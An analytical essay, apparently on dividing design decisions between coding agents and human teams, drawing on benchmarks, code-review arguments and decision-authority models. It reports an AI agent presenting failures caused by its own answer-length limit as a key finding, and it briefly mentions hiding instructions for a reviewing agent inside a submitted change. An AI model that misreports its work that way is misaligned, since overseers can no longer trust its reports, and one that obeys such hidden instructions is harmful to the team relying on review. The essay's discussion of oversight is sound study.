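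Models do worse on work that wasn't designed to be easy to score. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports how six models did on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% when graded by hand against that standard, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad trait in an agent that both proposes designs and chooses among them.

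An earlier round covered 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that models in that round did better at clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than at tasks that involved judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Epoch had to drop a chart-making task from the round because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

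A model can fall short of the standard on every task without having chosen badly every time, because one flaw can make an otherwise good piece of work fail. And Epoch's staff set the standard for their own jobs. Even so, these tasks look more like design work than TasteVal's do, because a good result has to suit a particular organisation.

Other tests show the same unevenness. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents looking for a new training method achieved at most 15% of the gains from a method that human researchers had devised. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code to serve models to users. A rule based on whether people or agents are better would need a separate answer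 for each kind of task, updated every few months.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is probably the test closest to choosing between two plans. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to say which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers. A defender of the agent could object that *TASTE* only measures agreement with people who may be wrong, whereas TasteVal measures what worked. That objection is good for research but weaker for the notification service, because a design that four developers don't want to maintain is worse for that reason alone.

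So the first claim holds where people have agreed on a measure and the agent can check its work against it, as when setting the time between retries. It fails, or at least lacks evidence, where people disagree about the measure.

### Whether human approval improves the result

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) makes the boldest case that human approval isn't worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing colleagues' code, and a change may wait a day or more for comments. Agents write more code than people did, but reviewers read no faster, so the queue grows. Reviewers under pressure then approve whatever looks plausible and passes the tests. Monperrus concludes that a separate agent should review most changes, with a person stepping in when the agent is uncertain or the risk is high.

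The paper presents no new data. Its claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code relies on a 2015 study of code review at Microsoft, when people wrote the code. Its argument about queues doesn't depend on that study. If agents produce 30 changes a day and the team can carefully review only 10, the backlog grows by 20 changes a day.

Monperrus answers several objections. A reviewing agent can silently miss a defect, so Monperrus suggests that a team run several independent ones, perhaps based on different models, and require them to agree. Kohli found that nine models' judgements were worth only about two independent votes, so this helps less than one would hope. The writing and reviewing agents might also miss the same security holes, so Monperrus would have a model specialised in security approve the change. Someone could also hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a submitted change,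 and Monperrus concedes that there is no complete defence against this. To the objection that architecture needs human judgement, Monperrus replies that line-by-line review never protected architecture, and that design documents, decision records and separate architecture reviews do so better.

Monperrus, the most outspoken opponent of human review, would therefore keep human approval for novel architecture, high-risk changes and regulated code, which leaves many design decisions with people. His argument about queues has little force for those decisions anyway, because the notification service has five design questions, not thirty a day. The difficulty is that a change that looks routine may contain a design decision, which will reach a person only if the reviewing agent recognises it.

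*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, before coding agents. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better.

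If agents keep improving, this finding suggests that human approval will stop helping and start hindering, one task at a time. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions. Tasks that involved creating content showed signs of gains, but they produced only about a tenth of the results. Generating designs is closer to creating content, and choosing one is closer to making a decision, so the average may not apply to either part of an architect's work.

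Models have become much stronger since 2023, so the AI is now the better partner on more tasks, but the pattern of results has changed less. Holstein and colleagues' picture experiment fits the earlier result, since only the selective bonus improved accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues had also found only three experiments in which people and AI divided the subtasks in advance, an arrangement that most teams with coding agents now use in some form. All these experiments relied on tasks with a right answer to score performance.

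Whether an agent's plans are worth reviewing before approval can depend on how long a bad plan would take to repair. Suppose an agent submits 100 plans, of which 95 are sound. A reviewer spends an hour on each, catches 30% of the unsound plans, and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones, which wastes four hours each time. The review takes 100 + 4.75 × 4 = 119 hours and catches 1.5 bad plans. If each bad plan would have taken three working weeks (120 hours) to repair, the review saves 180 hours of repairs and is worth doing. If each would have taken five hours, the review saves only 7.5 hours and is not worth doing.

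### Dividing the choice

The practitioners in the focus group reached a similar view without calculations. They agreed that human oversight should depend on criticality, which one participant defined as uncertainty combined with the cost of change. Another was willing to accept things without fully understanding them if the possible damage was bounded. A third became more scared as a change got closer to production and a database with ten million users.

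A simpler version of the rule depends only on reversibility. In his 2015 letter to Amazon's shareholders, Jeff Bezos calls decisions that are hard to undo "one-way doors" and the others "two-way doors". He warns that large organisations tend to use the slow procedure suited to one-way doors for most decisions, including many they could easily reverse. For a team with a coding agent, this means letting the agent choose whatever the team can easily change, and finding out later whether the choice was good.

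Who holds the authority also affects how hard people work, which neither rule takes into account. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that can let either a person or an AI decide. In the model, the AI's choices fit the organisation's aims better, but the person has to be motivated to find out what the options are worth, and has less reason to do so if the AI will decide.

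A simplified version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. The agent's choice is worth 100 points to the shop and 60 to the developer, while a design using the developer's favourite technologies is worth 80 to the shop and 100 to the developer. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, whoever decides takes the other's advice if uninformed, and nobody gets anything if neither is informed. Being informed a share *e* of the time takes the developer effort worth 50*e*² points. If the agent is informed a share *r* of the time, the developer's best choice of *e* is 1 − 0.6*r* when the developer has authority and 1 − *r* when the agent has it.

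| Agent informed | Who has the authority | Developer informed | Shop's average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Developer | 76% | 70.4 |
| 40% | Agent | 60% | 68.8 |
| 90% | Developer | 46% | 85.4 |
| 90% | Agent | 10% | 90.8 |

With the weaker agent, the shop should let the developer decide, even though the agent's choices suit the shop better. With the stronger agent, the shop gains 5.4 points by letting the agent decide, but the developer understands only 10% of the questions instead of 46%. The model includes the benefit of that understanding only for the decision at hand. If the team will need it later to correct the agent, giving up the 5.4 points may be reasonable.

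A mediocre agent can even be worse than none. Without an agent, the developer in this example would look into everything, and the shop would get 80 points, compared with 70.4 with the weaker agent. Athey and colleagues similarly find that an organisation that wants human effort may prefer to invest less in the AI's reliability. I doubt many companies would do this on purpose, but a team could get some of the same effect by having the agent withhold its recommendation on the few questions where the team wants its developers to think.

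### Three decisions in the notification service

The expected rework that tells an agent when to ask a question also gives a rough measure of criticality. The figures below are guesses of the kind a team could make in a few minutes:

| Decision | Chance of wanting a change | Work to change it | Expected rework | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time between retries | 50% | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | The agent |
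| Programming language | 2% | 200 hours | 4 hours | The team, in one line of the specification |
| Database | 25% | 120 hours | 30 hours | The team, after comparing alternatives |

The waiting time is the most uncertain of the three choices but the least important, so the agent should pick a value and mention it in the plan. The language needs little discussion because all four developers work in Python and expect to continue. Under a rule based on reversibility alone, the team would spend the most time on the language, since it would be the hardest to change. The database choice is both uncertain and consequential, because the shop may later send payment warnings through the same service. If careful comparison halves the chance of a wrong choice, it is worth up to 15 hours of the team's time.

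The rule counts the work of changing a decision but leaves out the harm done before the change. The developers need only six minutes to lengthen a waiting time that is too short, but they can't recall the duplicate emails it has caused. A team that uses the rule should therefore add the expected rework to the damage likely to occur before anyone discovers the mistake. This could mean that the agent no longer chooses some easily changed settings, especially those for payment warnings.

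Criticality also changes over time. The day before launch, the service has no data, and the team could switch databases in perhaps two hours. A year later, switching would take the 120 hours in the table. A choice that was harmless when the agent made it in the prototype may become critical without anyone making a new decision, so the team should decide on the database before the first customer's data arrives.

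But as agents improve, I expect the list of decisions that deserve a person's time to get shorter and include fewer technical ones. If an agent could migrate the whole service in six hours, the expected rework for the database would fall from 30 hours to 1.5, and half a day of comparison would no longer be worthwhile. The focus group wondered whether maintainability would still matter once AI can rewrite entire systems, but didn't settle the question. Some commitments stay hard to change however fast the agent works, such as a two-year contract with a hosting firm or a recovery time promised to customers.

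The rule's weakest point is that somebody has to apply it. If the agent rates its own decisions, a design choice that it wrongly rates as routine goes through without anyone being asked. But people can't rate every decision, because that would take the time the rule was meant to save. They can, however, name certain kinds of decision in advance, such as anything that stores customer data, signs a contract or sends a message to a customer, and have an automatic check stop the agent whenever a change touches one of them. The check will also stop some trivial changes, so the team will have to keep the list short enough that people still read what the check stops.
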